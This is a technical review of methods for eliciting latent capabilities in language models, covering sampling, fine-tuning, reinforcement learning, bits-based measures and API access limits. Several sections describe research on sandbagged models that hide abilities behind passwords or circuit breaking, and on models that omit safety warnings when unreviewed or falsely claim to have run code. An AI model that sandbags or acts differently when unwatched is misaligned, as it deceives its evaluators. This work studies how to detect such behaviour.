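d/dα log[A / (1 − A)] = (mean log-likelihood of correct responses) − (mean log-likelihood of wrong responses),

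where both means are over responses from the sharpened distribution. A little more sharpening therefore helps on a question exactly when the model's correct responses have a higher average log-likelihood than its wrong ones.

Sharpening can greatly reduce accuracy when the most probable response is wrong. Suppose ten different correct solutions each have a probability of 6% and a single wrong one has 40%. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time. Raising each probability to the power α and renormalizing reduces this to 18% with α = 2 and about half a percent with α = 4. As α grows, accuracy depends increasingly on whether the single most probable response is correct.

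Xiao and colleagues tested five values of α on 20 MATH500 questions. Using α = 4 for every question gave an accuracy 17 points lower than using the best value for each. Picking the best of five noisy results exaggerates this gap, but the best amount of sharpening clearly differed widely between questions.

Their own method adjusts α for each question by checking whether answers that agree with one another also have a higher likelihood. It reached 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The method ends with a majority vote over many samples, which may explain part of its lead over Karan and Du's 74.8%.

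The equation provides a way to forecast elicitation directly from likelihood. An evaluator with an answer key could sample ordinary responses to each question, compare the average log-likelihoods of the right and wrong ones, and predict where sharpening would help. But the difference between those averages can change sign as α rises, so a measurement at α = 1 might not predict the result at α = 4. Xiao and colleagues' main results are average accuracies, which don't show how well such a forecast would work on individual questions.

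### Base models with a different way of decoding

A suitable decoding method for base models might remove some of the advantage that instruction-trained models have over them. Munjal and colleagues tested this on 16 models in January 2026. For base models, they started one response with each of the most probable first tokens and decoded the rest greedily. For instruction-trained models, they sampled repeatedly. Both kinds of model got 20 attempts and no worked examples.

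On GSM8K, the base versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 beat the instruction-trained versions by 33 and 31 points. On MedCalc they led by 7 and 6 points, but the instruction-trained versions of Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 beat their base versions.

The gaps on GSM8K probably reflect the test setup more than ability. With eight worked examples in the prompt, instruction-trained Kimi K2 solved 95.8% of the problems and its base version 97.9%, so the instruction-trained model could clearly do the mathematics. The two decoding methods also differ in how varied their attempts are. Forcing different openings guarantees some variety, whereas Kim and No found that post-trained models often begin nearly every solution the same way. Munjal and colleagues leave it to future work to apply the same decoding method to both kinds of model. The size of the gap can also depend on the marking program. On MATH500,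 Qwen3 14B's base version led by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another.

These results show that a base model's score under ordinary prompting can be far below what the model can do. They don't show whether likelihood would have identified the models that gained, and a comparison that changes both the model and the decoding method would be a poor way to test this.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

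Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. Given tasks x and good answers y, training lowers

−Σ log P(y | x),

so the demonstrated answers become more probable and, if the model generalises, so do good answers to similar tasks. It requires labelled data, a training run and access to the weights. On models trained to hide a skill behind a password, a few good demonstrations often restored it, which makes fine-tuning one of the strongest elicitation methods available.

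In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary Llama 3.1 base models to mark claims such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B" as true or false. With a carefully optimised prompt and no examples, accuracy was often no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on about 2,500 correctly labelled claims, the 8-billion-parameter model judged GSM8K solutions with 78.1% accuracy, and the 70-billion-parameter model judged TruthfulQA answers with 92.0% accuracy.

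The larger model is unlikely to have learned most of the relevant facts from 2,500 labels, so much of its improvement on TruthfulQA probably came from knowledge it already had. But a model can also learn a test's conventions from labels, as a probe can. TruthfulQA is built around popular misconceptions, so a model could learn from the labels to distrust familiar-sounding answers.

Fine-tuning directly raises the likelihood of the labelled answers. Answers with a higher starting likelihood need the smallest change, but they won't necessarily gain the most, because they also have the least room to improve. In Han and colleagues' experiments with weight decay, some models with a worse pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning, which is a reason for caution when forecasting across models.

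### Labels from the model itself

Wen and colleagues developed a method that removes the correct labels. It searches for a set of labels that the base model finds easy to predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. For a set D of claims xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions).

α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. To calculate the first term, the program takes each label in turn, puts the other labelled claims in the prompt as examples, and reads the label's log-probability. The sum is high if all the labels seem to follow one rule that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. Labelling every claim true would also make the labels highly predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as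 correct.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so the program builds the set gradually:

- It gives eight claims random labels.
- It picks another claim and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the rest, then resolves any contradictions.
- It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it still keeps the change occasionally, and less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape from a bad start.

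The table compares the accuracy of models trained on these labels with that of models trained on other labels. The reference labels are the correct ones, except on Alpaca, where they come from human annotators.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
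| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

This is strong evidence of latent ability, because no answer key guided the labelling. Human annotators were only 60% accurate on the blog posts, so the model's accuracy can't have come from copying them. Wen and colleagues also compared the model's own labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, using each set as examples in a prompt. The model's own labels worked much better, so a general tolerance for wrong labels can't explain the method's success, at least with prompting. The base models may have seen some of the public benchmarks during training, and the researchers could not check whether Llama had.

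Unsupervised elicitation works only if the model readily applies the intended rule to the claims. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method's accuracy was no better than guessing. A model can detect the word "sun", but nothing in the task suggested that mentioning it made a poem better. The method can therefore fail because the search found a different rule, even when the model has the ability.

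U can be computed from likelihoods without correct labels, but a high score shows only that the model has found a consistent rule, so it does not guarantee that elicitation will succeed. On the poems, that rule could have been a conventional idea of literary quality. An evaluator still needs a few trusted labels to know whether the rule was the intended one.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

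GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in Karan and Du's comparison, samples a group of solutions to each problem, checks the final answers, and raises the probability of the tokens in above-average solutions while lowering it for those in below-average ones. This requires many generations per problem and repeated weight updates, but no worked solutions.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing solutions more frequent. In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their main evidence, as Wen and colleagues summarise it, is that base models match or overtake their trained versions on pass@k when k is large enough.

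Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 problems, a base model solves 60 with a probability of 10% per attempt and can't solve the rest. After training, it solves 40 of those 60 with a probability of 90% per attempt and never solves the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 36%, but pass@100 falls from about 60% to 40%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but there are fewer problems it can solve at all.

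Likelihood measurements support the same conclusion. Karan and Du measured the likelihood that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned to MATH500 solutions written by its GRPO-trained version. These solutions were heavily concentrated where the original model's average log-likelihood was highest. Sharpened sampling, which involves no training, produced a wider range of solutions, and its pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every tested k greater than 1. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), infers from such findings that continuations to which a base model assigns higher probability tend to be correct more often. This can hold on average but fail on particular questions, as Xiao and colleagues' equation shows.

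Pass@k can overstate a model's ability because it counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Short numerical answers are harder to guess, but a flawed solution can still end in the right number. A base model's lead at large k may therefore partly reflect more varied guessing. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would reduce this problem.

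Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that, after unusually long reinforcement learning on varied tasks, a small model solved problems that its base model had failed in every attempt. This supports the opposing view because it is hard to explain as a modest shift towards solutions the model already produced. However, failing every attempt doesn't prove that the base model had zero probability of solving these problems.

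Enough rounds of training might let a model reliably solve problems that the base model had essentially no chance of solving. At first, such problems provide almost no signal, because GRPO learns from a problem only when some solutions in the group succeed and others fail. Xiao and colleagues show that the expected variation in reward is proportional to A(1 − A), where A is the success rate, so it almost vanishes on problems that the model nearly always fails. With eight solutions per problem and a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups contain no correct solution. But practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until these provide a signal too.

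Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends partly on what "latent" means. If a latent capability is any solution with a probability above zero, nearly everything is latent, because softmax gives every token some probability. If it is a solution that a realistic number of attempts would find, reinforcement learning can create abilities, and the disagreement is about how often it does. There is good evidence that it mostly amplifies existing abilities in models of about 7 billion parameters trained fairly briefly on mathematics. This evidence doesn't settle what much longer training on varied tasks does.

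The base model's success rate is a better starting point for forecasting than the likelihood of a gold solution, because it determines how much GRPO can initially learn from a problem. Karan and Du's likelihoods describe where the trained model's solutions ended up. A forecast would require measuring the likelihoods of correct and wrong solutions before training, then checking which problems improved. Li and colleagues tested a forecast across models, made before reinforcement learning. It ranked their three base models correctly, but with so few models, that could easily be luck.

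## Telling an unelicited capability from a missing one

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not use it under that prompt. Its wrong answers can look the same in both cases. If training corrects them, it may have taught the model the ability or elicited one it already had.

The type of training doesn't establish whether a capability was missing beforehand or only unelicited (*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, 2026). Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

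Evaluators also have to decide what counts as having an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition leaves out abilities that appear only after light fine-tuning, although anyone with access to the weights could use them.

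### Models with a planted ability

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models in which they have hidden an ability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned capable models on two kinds of example. If the prompt contained a password, the example answer was a good one, and if it didn't, the answer came from a much weaker model. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, for instance, learned to program like a model with 1 billion unless it saw the password. Accuracy with the password then gives a known ceiling, and researchers can calculate how much of the gap a method recovers without it:

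recovery = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with password − locked accuracy).

If a model scores 10% when locked, 70% with the password and 55% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the gap.

On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often closed most of the gap. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, it took a few hundred demonstrations. A one-letter answer gives the model little information and is easy to memorise, whereas a complete program shows in detail what kind of answer the evaluator wants.

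The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Llama 7B, a mediocre model, supplied them, accuracy rose above Llama's own but often stayed far below the ceiling, no matter how many it supplied. This is a problem for evaluators who suspect a model is better at a task than the people or models available to demonstrate it.

Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored a model's ability in the others, and usually did so even when each area had its own password. Algebra solutions can't have taught the model geometry, so this is strong evidence that the training elicited an existing ability. Evaluators can look for the same effect in models whose abilities they don't know.

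Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the gap in programming. It worked less well on mathematics because the locked model, which was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, almost never reached a correct solution that training could reward.

More recent results show that the best method depends on how the ability was hidden. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared methods on four Mistral models built by Hofstätter and colleagues for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Two of the models had ordinary password locks. The other two had gone through circuit breaking, which trains a model's hidden states to go astray in chosen situations. The table shows accuracy after elicitation:

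| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Starting the reply for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
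| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Worked examples beat full fine-tuning by 30 and 34 points on the password-locked models, but did worse by 32 points on the circuit-broken base model. An evaluator who relied on only one method would have missed most of the ability in the models where that method did worse.

Fine-tuning may have done badly because of the demonstrations, which Niyigaba and colleagues took from MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that multiple-choice questions need many demonstrations and that demonstrations from outside the locked subject do little. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials for full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model.

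Worked examples may have done well because the models' locks were easy to bypass. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU model to fail even when the prompt contained a correctly solved question, but they warn that their models are a poor test of prompting methods because they made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts.

The ranking of methods also changed between models when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to answer MMLU questions wrongly. With Qwen3-32B, five worked examples brought accuracy to 73.0%, and full fine-tuning brought it to 63.6%. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy was 15.6% with the five examples and 68.1% with full fine-tuning.

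*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports much better recovery from a method that changes the model's hidden states as it answers, but not its weights. On released password-locked models, the method recovered 99% of the gap for an instruction-trained Mistral, 94% for a base Mistral and 44% for Gemma 2 9B. Random changes to the hidden states recovered almost nothing. On eleven other locked models, the method did about as well as fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can evidently work on password locks with a suitable setup.

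### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

High recovery on a planted model is useful to an evaluator only if natural abilities respond similarly. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why they might not. A password lock can follow a simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers also trained their models to do the task well before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to recover than an untrained one. And because the weak answers came from a model trained to imitate the strong one, even the locked models made serious attempts that reinforcement learning could improve.

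One experiment tested a possible difference directly, using small models that applied a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and were then locked through fine-tuning, while others learned the task and the lock together from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data. That was still a small amount, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial.

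Planted models also differ in how well they resist elicitation. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares several ways of building models that withhold the solution to a security problem. One or two training steps, each on two examples, were enough to get some correct solutions out of every existing type. A new type, designed to be more robust, withstood this much training but not much more. Some ways of withholding the solution resisted single prompts but weakened over several turns of conversation, while others failed against every method.

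The same study checks whether hiding the ability damaged it. The locked model still named the correct vulnerability in its written reasoning about as often as the original model did, and then withheld it. Without such a check, researchers can't interpret how much of the ability training recovers. Low recovery may mean that the lock damaged the ability, and high recovery may mean that the training repaired damage instead of revealing what was hidden.

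In natural cases, nobody knows in advance whether a capability is unelicited or missing, but researchers can look for abilities that appear occasionally and see how they respond to training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, did this with the codes that a medical database assigns to symptoms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for each of 800 codes 50 times, and treated a code as latent knowledge if at least one reply was correct. Then they fine-tuned the model on all 800 and recorded when it first gave each code under greedy decoding.

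| | Average time to learn | Learned after 20 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Codes correct in at least one of 50 samples | 2.9 passes | 98.4% |
| Codes never correct in 50 samples | 11.4 passes | 69.7% |

The percentages imply that only about 60 of the 800 codes were in the first group. Roughly nine out of ten codes that the model produced correctly at the end were therefore ones it had never produced in 50 attempts before fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught new codes rather than drawing out ones already learned. Comparing accuracy before and after training would not have separated the two kinds, but the speed of learning helped to distinguish them.

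The codes in the first group also tended to be better known. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi controlled for how often the codes appeared in the medical literature and how many diseases the database linked to each symptom. Codes with latent knowledge were still about 2.7 times as likely as those without it to be learned at any given point in training, averaged over the whole run.

Fifty samples give only a coarse measure of a code's probability, because a code with a 1% probability would appear in none of them about 60% of the time. Scoring the correct code's likelihood would measure such small probabilities directly. The study didn't do this, so it supports forecasting from the model's probabilities but doesn't test log-likelihood itself.

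### Measuring how much training adds

Learning speed depends on the number of examples, how much information each contains and how far performance improves. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) combines these into one quantity, measured in bits.

Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. That person sends the answers one at a time, using the model's probabilities to compress them. Each answer takes as many bits as its negative base-2 log-likelihood. After each answer, both people train their copies on it in the same way and use the updated model for the next one. The total is the number of bits needed to encode the training data while learning from it.

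Some of this total would remain even with the finished model, because it still can't predict every answer perfectly. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts that part:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss in bits on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. So EDL is a likelihood measure taken over the course of training.

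Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models train on the same 2,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per answer, the loss from guessing, and end at 0.1. The first model's loss drops abruptly after 8 examples, while the second's falls evenly over all 2,000.

| | Cost while learning | Cost under the final model | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drop after 8 examples | 8 × 1 + 1,992 × 0.1 = 207 bits | 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 bits | about 7 bits |
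| Even fall over 2,000 examples | 2,000 × 0.55 = 1,100 bits | 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 bits | 900 bits |

The two models improve by the same amount, but the first absorbs less than a hundredth as much information. That would make sense if it could already do the task and needed only enough information to select which of its abilities to apply.

Donoway and colleagues also propose tracking how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. When training elicits an ability, the value should fall from the start, because later examples add little. When training teaches the ability, the value may rise at first, because examples become more useful as the model builds up the skill. In the invented case, as the training set grows from 20 to 200 to 2,000 questions, EDL per example falls from 0.36 to 0.036 to 0.0036 bits for the first model and rises from 0.0045 to 0.045 to 0.45 bits for the second.

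EDL stays near zero when the training answers are random, because memorising them doesn't lower the model's loss on new questions. Evaluators can therefore check their measurement by training once with the answers shuffled. If EDL is then clearly above zero, something is wrong with the measurement, for example because some test questions also occur in the training set.

A low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because some tasks are simply easy to learn. For example, if the correct option is always the longest one, a model could learn this pattern from a few examples without any knowledge of the subject. EDL also depends on the training settings, so comparisons between models are fair only if those settings are the same.

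The answer format can distort the measure in the other direction, because the first answers take many extra bits to encode if the model would have begun its reply with something other than a letter. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or first converting all outputs to a standard form.

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance, whereas teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

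The most convincing experiment is one that Donoway and colleagues summarise from their companion work. They first taught models a skill in a different form, such as multiplication written with operators, and then trained them on the task of interest. The earlier training reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the EDL pattern changed from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. As with a password lock, the researchers knew that the ability was present, but nobody had trained the model to hide it. The experiment therefore resembles natural cases more closely than password locking does, though the skills were simple.

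### Training only a few parameters

A related approach limits how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, with the rest fixed, recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap.

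One hundred 16-bit parameters can hold at most 200 bytes, about two sentences of text. That is too little to hold a subject like science or mathematics, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the other weights. But closing half of the gap was the best result, not the typical one, and some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, which is the easiest failure to correct. Tens of thousands of parameters could hold a good deal of new information, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence that the ability was latent.

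The same idea can distinguish models that behave identically when prompted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden unwanted behaviour, such as leaving out warnings about danger when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the reply. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt did not distinguish the models in any pair. They then trained 5% of each model's parameters on overt examples of the behaviour, and in every pair the model that already had it learned it faster.

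They also tested natural cases. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run, but it takes a large search to find prompts that make it do this. After training 5% of the added weights, it did this 64% as much as after training all of them. Two behaviours that the same search had never found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, reached 0% by the same measure. The difference disappeared when all the weights were trained, because the model learned all three behaviours, and when too few were trained, because it learned none.

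These experiments test a model's tendencies rather than its abilities, since any large language model can write an angry reply. Kane and colleagues still show why a model's learning speed should be compared with a baseline, either the speed of a similar model without the trait or the same model's speed on a similar task that there is no reason to expect it to learn easily.

### False signs of a latent ability

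Benchmark questions and their solutions circulate on the web, and a model that has memorised them may assign the correct answers a high likelihood without being able to solve new problems. If an ordinary prompt doesn't lead the model to recall the solutions, it scores poorly despite the high likelihood, which is the same pattern an unelicited capability would produce.

Fine-tuning can make this error worse. Suppose an evaluator trains the model on 20 problems from the benchmark and tests it on the rest. The training may teach the model to reply in the layout of the memorised page, so it starts reciting the other solutions too. Accuracy then jumps after a few examples and EDL is low, although the model still can't solve new problems. Learning curves and EDL can't distinguish this from eliciting the wider skill, because reciting the solutions is also a latent ability. To show that the wider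 skill is missing, the evaluator has to test the model on problems written after its training data was collected.

Likelihood can help reveal the problem. If published solutions have far fewer bits per byte than new solutions of the same style and difficulty, the model has probably seen the published ones. This comparison can mislead if the new problems turn out to be harder or cover less familiar topics. When the ability is recalling individual facts, as with the medical codes, the evaluator wants to measure memory and new items would be meaningless, so the best available check is to vary the wording of the question.

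Lucky guesses, which inflate pass@k, can also falsely suggest a capability, especially when there are few possible answers. The medical database has 18,961 entries, so 50 random guesses would include the right code only about 0.3% of the time. One success in 50 is therefore fairly good evidence of capability when the answer is a code, but no evidence when the question has four options.

When real models guess, they give common answers more often than rare ones. An evaluator can allow for this by also checking the replies to each question against the correct answer to a different question. If 50 attempts per question include the right answer for 60% of questions and the mismatched answer for 55%, nearly all of the apparent success is luck.

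Trying many prompts or testing at many points during training creates the same problem, because one of the attempts will do well by accident. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi held out 379 codes that the model had got wrong from a second database, and tested the model on them after each of 20 passes of training on other codes. They counted a code as learned if the model got it right after any pass, and even by this generous standard it learned only 5.8% of them.

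Training that teaches the task is the hardest false sign of an existing capability to rule out, because the model really can do the task afterward. Evaluators can limit this risk by training on few examples, testing parts of the skill that the examples don't cover, and giving the same training to a model that lacks the ability.

### A procedure, applied to chess

The order of the tests matters because an early mistake can make every later result misleading. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find the best move in a chess position. The test has 300 published puzzles, each with four lettered moves, and the model answers 27% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The figures in this example are invented.

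The evaluator should first check the format by reading some replies and looking at the probabilities at the point where the answer should appear. Here the four answer letters have a combined probability of 98%, so the format isn't the problem.

The evaluator next collects positions from games played after the model's training data ended and uses a chess program to find the best moves. To compare these positions with the published puzzles by likelihood, without asking a question, the evaluator writes each position as the record of a game so far and compares the probabilities of the four moves as continuations. The model gives the best move the highest probability in 80% of the published puzzles but only 38% of the new positions. Much of its apparent skill on the published puzzles is probably memory, so the evaluator drops them.

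The 38% is still well above chance, which suggests that the model has learned something about good moves that its answers don't reflect. It might only have learned which moves are common, so the evaluator checks how often the best move would rank as most likely from its general frequency alone, without the position. If that gives 25%, the position must be contributing to the 38%. A result of 25% with the position included would have been only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, because some skills appear only when a model writes out its reasoning.

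The evaluator then tries prompts, with worked examples and with room for reasoning, because training is unnecessary if one succeeds. With the best of 20 prompts, the model gets 33% of 100 new positions right, but only 26% of another 300. Guessing on 100 questions would also produce a best score of about 33% in 20 attempts. If a prompt had reached 60% on the second set, without containing chess advice that solved the positions, the evaluator could have concluded that the model had the ability and stopped there.

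When prompts fail, the likelihood a model assigns to a correct written analysis can indicate why. If only the opening words are improbable, the model may just be unfamiliar with the style. It may lack the knowledge if the improbable words are the ones that state what a chess piece attacks.

Fine-tuning comes last, with training sets of several sizes and two comparisons. One is a weaker model that plays chess badly under every prompt and gets identical training. The other is a version of chess with altered rules, which no model can have met before, so it shows how quickly the model under test learns something new. The table shows accuracy on new positions that none of the models trained on:

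| Training positions | Model under test, chess | Weaker model, chess | Model under test, altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| 30 | 45% | 26% | 25% |
| 300 | 62% | 29% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 55% | 57% |

After 10,000 positions, all three columns look like success, so an evaluator who ran only this test could not tell whether the model already knew any chess. The first 300 positions are much more informative. The weaker model gains almost nothing from them, so the task isn't trivial, and the model under test isn't just a fast learner, because it learns the altered game slowly. Most likely, it already had most of the skill.

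EDL expresses the difference in bits. If the loss on the answers falls evenly from 2 bits to 1.2 over 300 positions and then stays there, training adds about 120 bits. If the same fall takes 10,000 positions, training adds about 4,000 bits.

The evaluator also uses the likelihoods measured before training to divide the new positions into the 38% where the best move already had the highest probability and the 62% where it didn't. After training on 300 positions, the model gets 85% of the first group right and 48% of the second. To check whether the first group is simply easier, the evaluator looks at the weaker model, which scores 58% and 53% on the same groups after training on 10,000 positions. The much larger gap for the model under test suggests that its earlier probabilities reflected knowledge that training then brought out. In a real case, this would be evidence that likelihood can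 forecast the effect of elicitation for individual questions.

### Why failure doesn't prove absence

Suppose instead that the model under test had learned chess as slowly as the weaker model. The evaluator could then say that these methods had found no latent ability. To judge how strongly this suggests that the ability is missing, the evaluator needs to know how often the methods succeed when an ability is present. The evaluator can estimate this by planting chess skill behind a password in a similar model and repeating the whole procedure on it. If the procedure misses the planted skill, its failure on the original model is little evidence that the ability is missing.

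Better elicitation methods make a failure stronger evidence that an ability is missing. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the ability is present. If the procedure finds 90% of abilities that are present and never reports one that isn't, a failure lowers the chance to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it finds only 60% of them, the chance is still 29%. Adding methods can lower the chance further, but it reaches zero only if the procedure never misses an ability that is present.

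Nobody knows the success rate for natural abilities. Planted models could overstate it, because the researchers trained the hidden skill to a high level and the locks are often shallow. They could also understate it, because most natural failures involve no training to hide anything. It is also hard to choose one figure from planted models, because full fine-tuning brought one of Hofstätter's models to 58% and another to 18%.

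Greenblatt and colleagues also note that there might always be a hard-to-find prompt that elicits the capability. Fine-tuning avoids the search for a prompt but needs good demonstrations, and reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can all fail if the model rarely shows the ability and is better at the task than anything the evaluator can demonstrate.

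Low likelihoods don't show that a capability is missing, since they cover only the wordings and reasoning that the evaluator thought to score. A failed search can support a claim with stated limits, for example that 300 demonstrations and 20 kinds of prompt did not raise this model's accuracy on new positions above 30%, while the same effort recovered most of the skill in a locked model of similar size.

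## Elicitation in the testing of deployed models

Outside evaluators can only partly search a commercial model for latent ability, because they usually reach it through an application programming interface (API) that takes in text and returns text. They can change the prompt, the number of attempts and the software around the model, but they rarely have access to the weights and often can't read token probabilities.

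### Who can still read token probabilities

In 2023, Hu and Levy lost the ability to score any text they chose. Later that year, OpenAI offered narrower access for its chat models, with an API that returned the log probability of each token in the model's own reply, along with a few of the most likely alternatives at each position (*Using logprobs*, 2023). An evaluator could see that "B" was a close second to "C", but could not submit a gold solution or a true statement and get back its likelihood.

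An evaluator can get around this, slowly, if the API also lets them fix the start of the reply, as a beta feature in DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* does. The evaluator supplies the gold text up to some point, asks for one more token, looks up the next gold token among the alternatives, and repeats. The method fails at the first gold token that isn't on the list.

Several leading models no longer offer even the narrower access:

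| Provider | Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | Gemini 3 series | No longer returned |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available, according to a user |
| Anthropic | Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Requests ignored |

OpenAI's *Changelog* says that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log probabilities. For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol has no "none" setting, so it can't return log probabilities.

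A log-probability setting may not work even when a provider permits its use. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested four earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for two or more. One way of making the request succeeded on all four models but returned no probabilities. Pydantic, a maker of Python software, documents a log-probability setting for xAI's models, but this doesn't guarantee that the setting works either.

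Google has withdrawn log probabilities from its newer Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced the feature on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that it had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and then stopped. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities and that this is intended.

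According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. An evaluation program could therefore finish without an error and collect no log probabilities.

Without probabilities, evaluators can sample many replies and count how often each answer appears. For a model that reasons before answering, this estimates the answer's total probability over all the reasoning the model might write, which is the more useful quantity. But providers have restricted sampling too. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1, so evaluators can't request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0. Those Claude models also fix top-p at 0.99, which normally excludes the least probable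 tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 1%. An answer that depends on an excluded token will never appear, however many replies the evaluator collects.

### How METR allows for abilities not yet drawn out

In METR's elicitation guidelines, a measured score is a starting point for estimating what a model could do after further work. PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, a machine-written summary, describes the process as applying basic elicitation, observing how the model fails, and then directing more effort at those failures.

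It is hard to decide which failures are spurious, meaning that a modest fix would remove them. A model that chooses the right command but formats it wrongly may have failed spuriously, while one that follows a hopeless plan until its time runs out probably hasn't. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, and 15 of its failures look like formatting errors. Counting all 15 as successes gives an estimate of 55%. But if the evaluator fixes the format and reruns those tasks, the model may still fail some of them for other reasons. If it completes only six, the better estimate is 46%. METR warns of such overestimates in its guide to evaluating autonomous systems.

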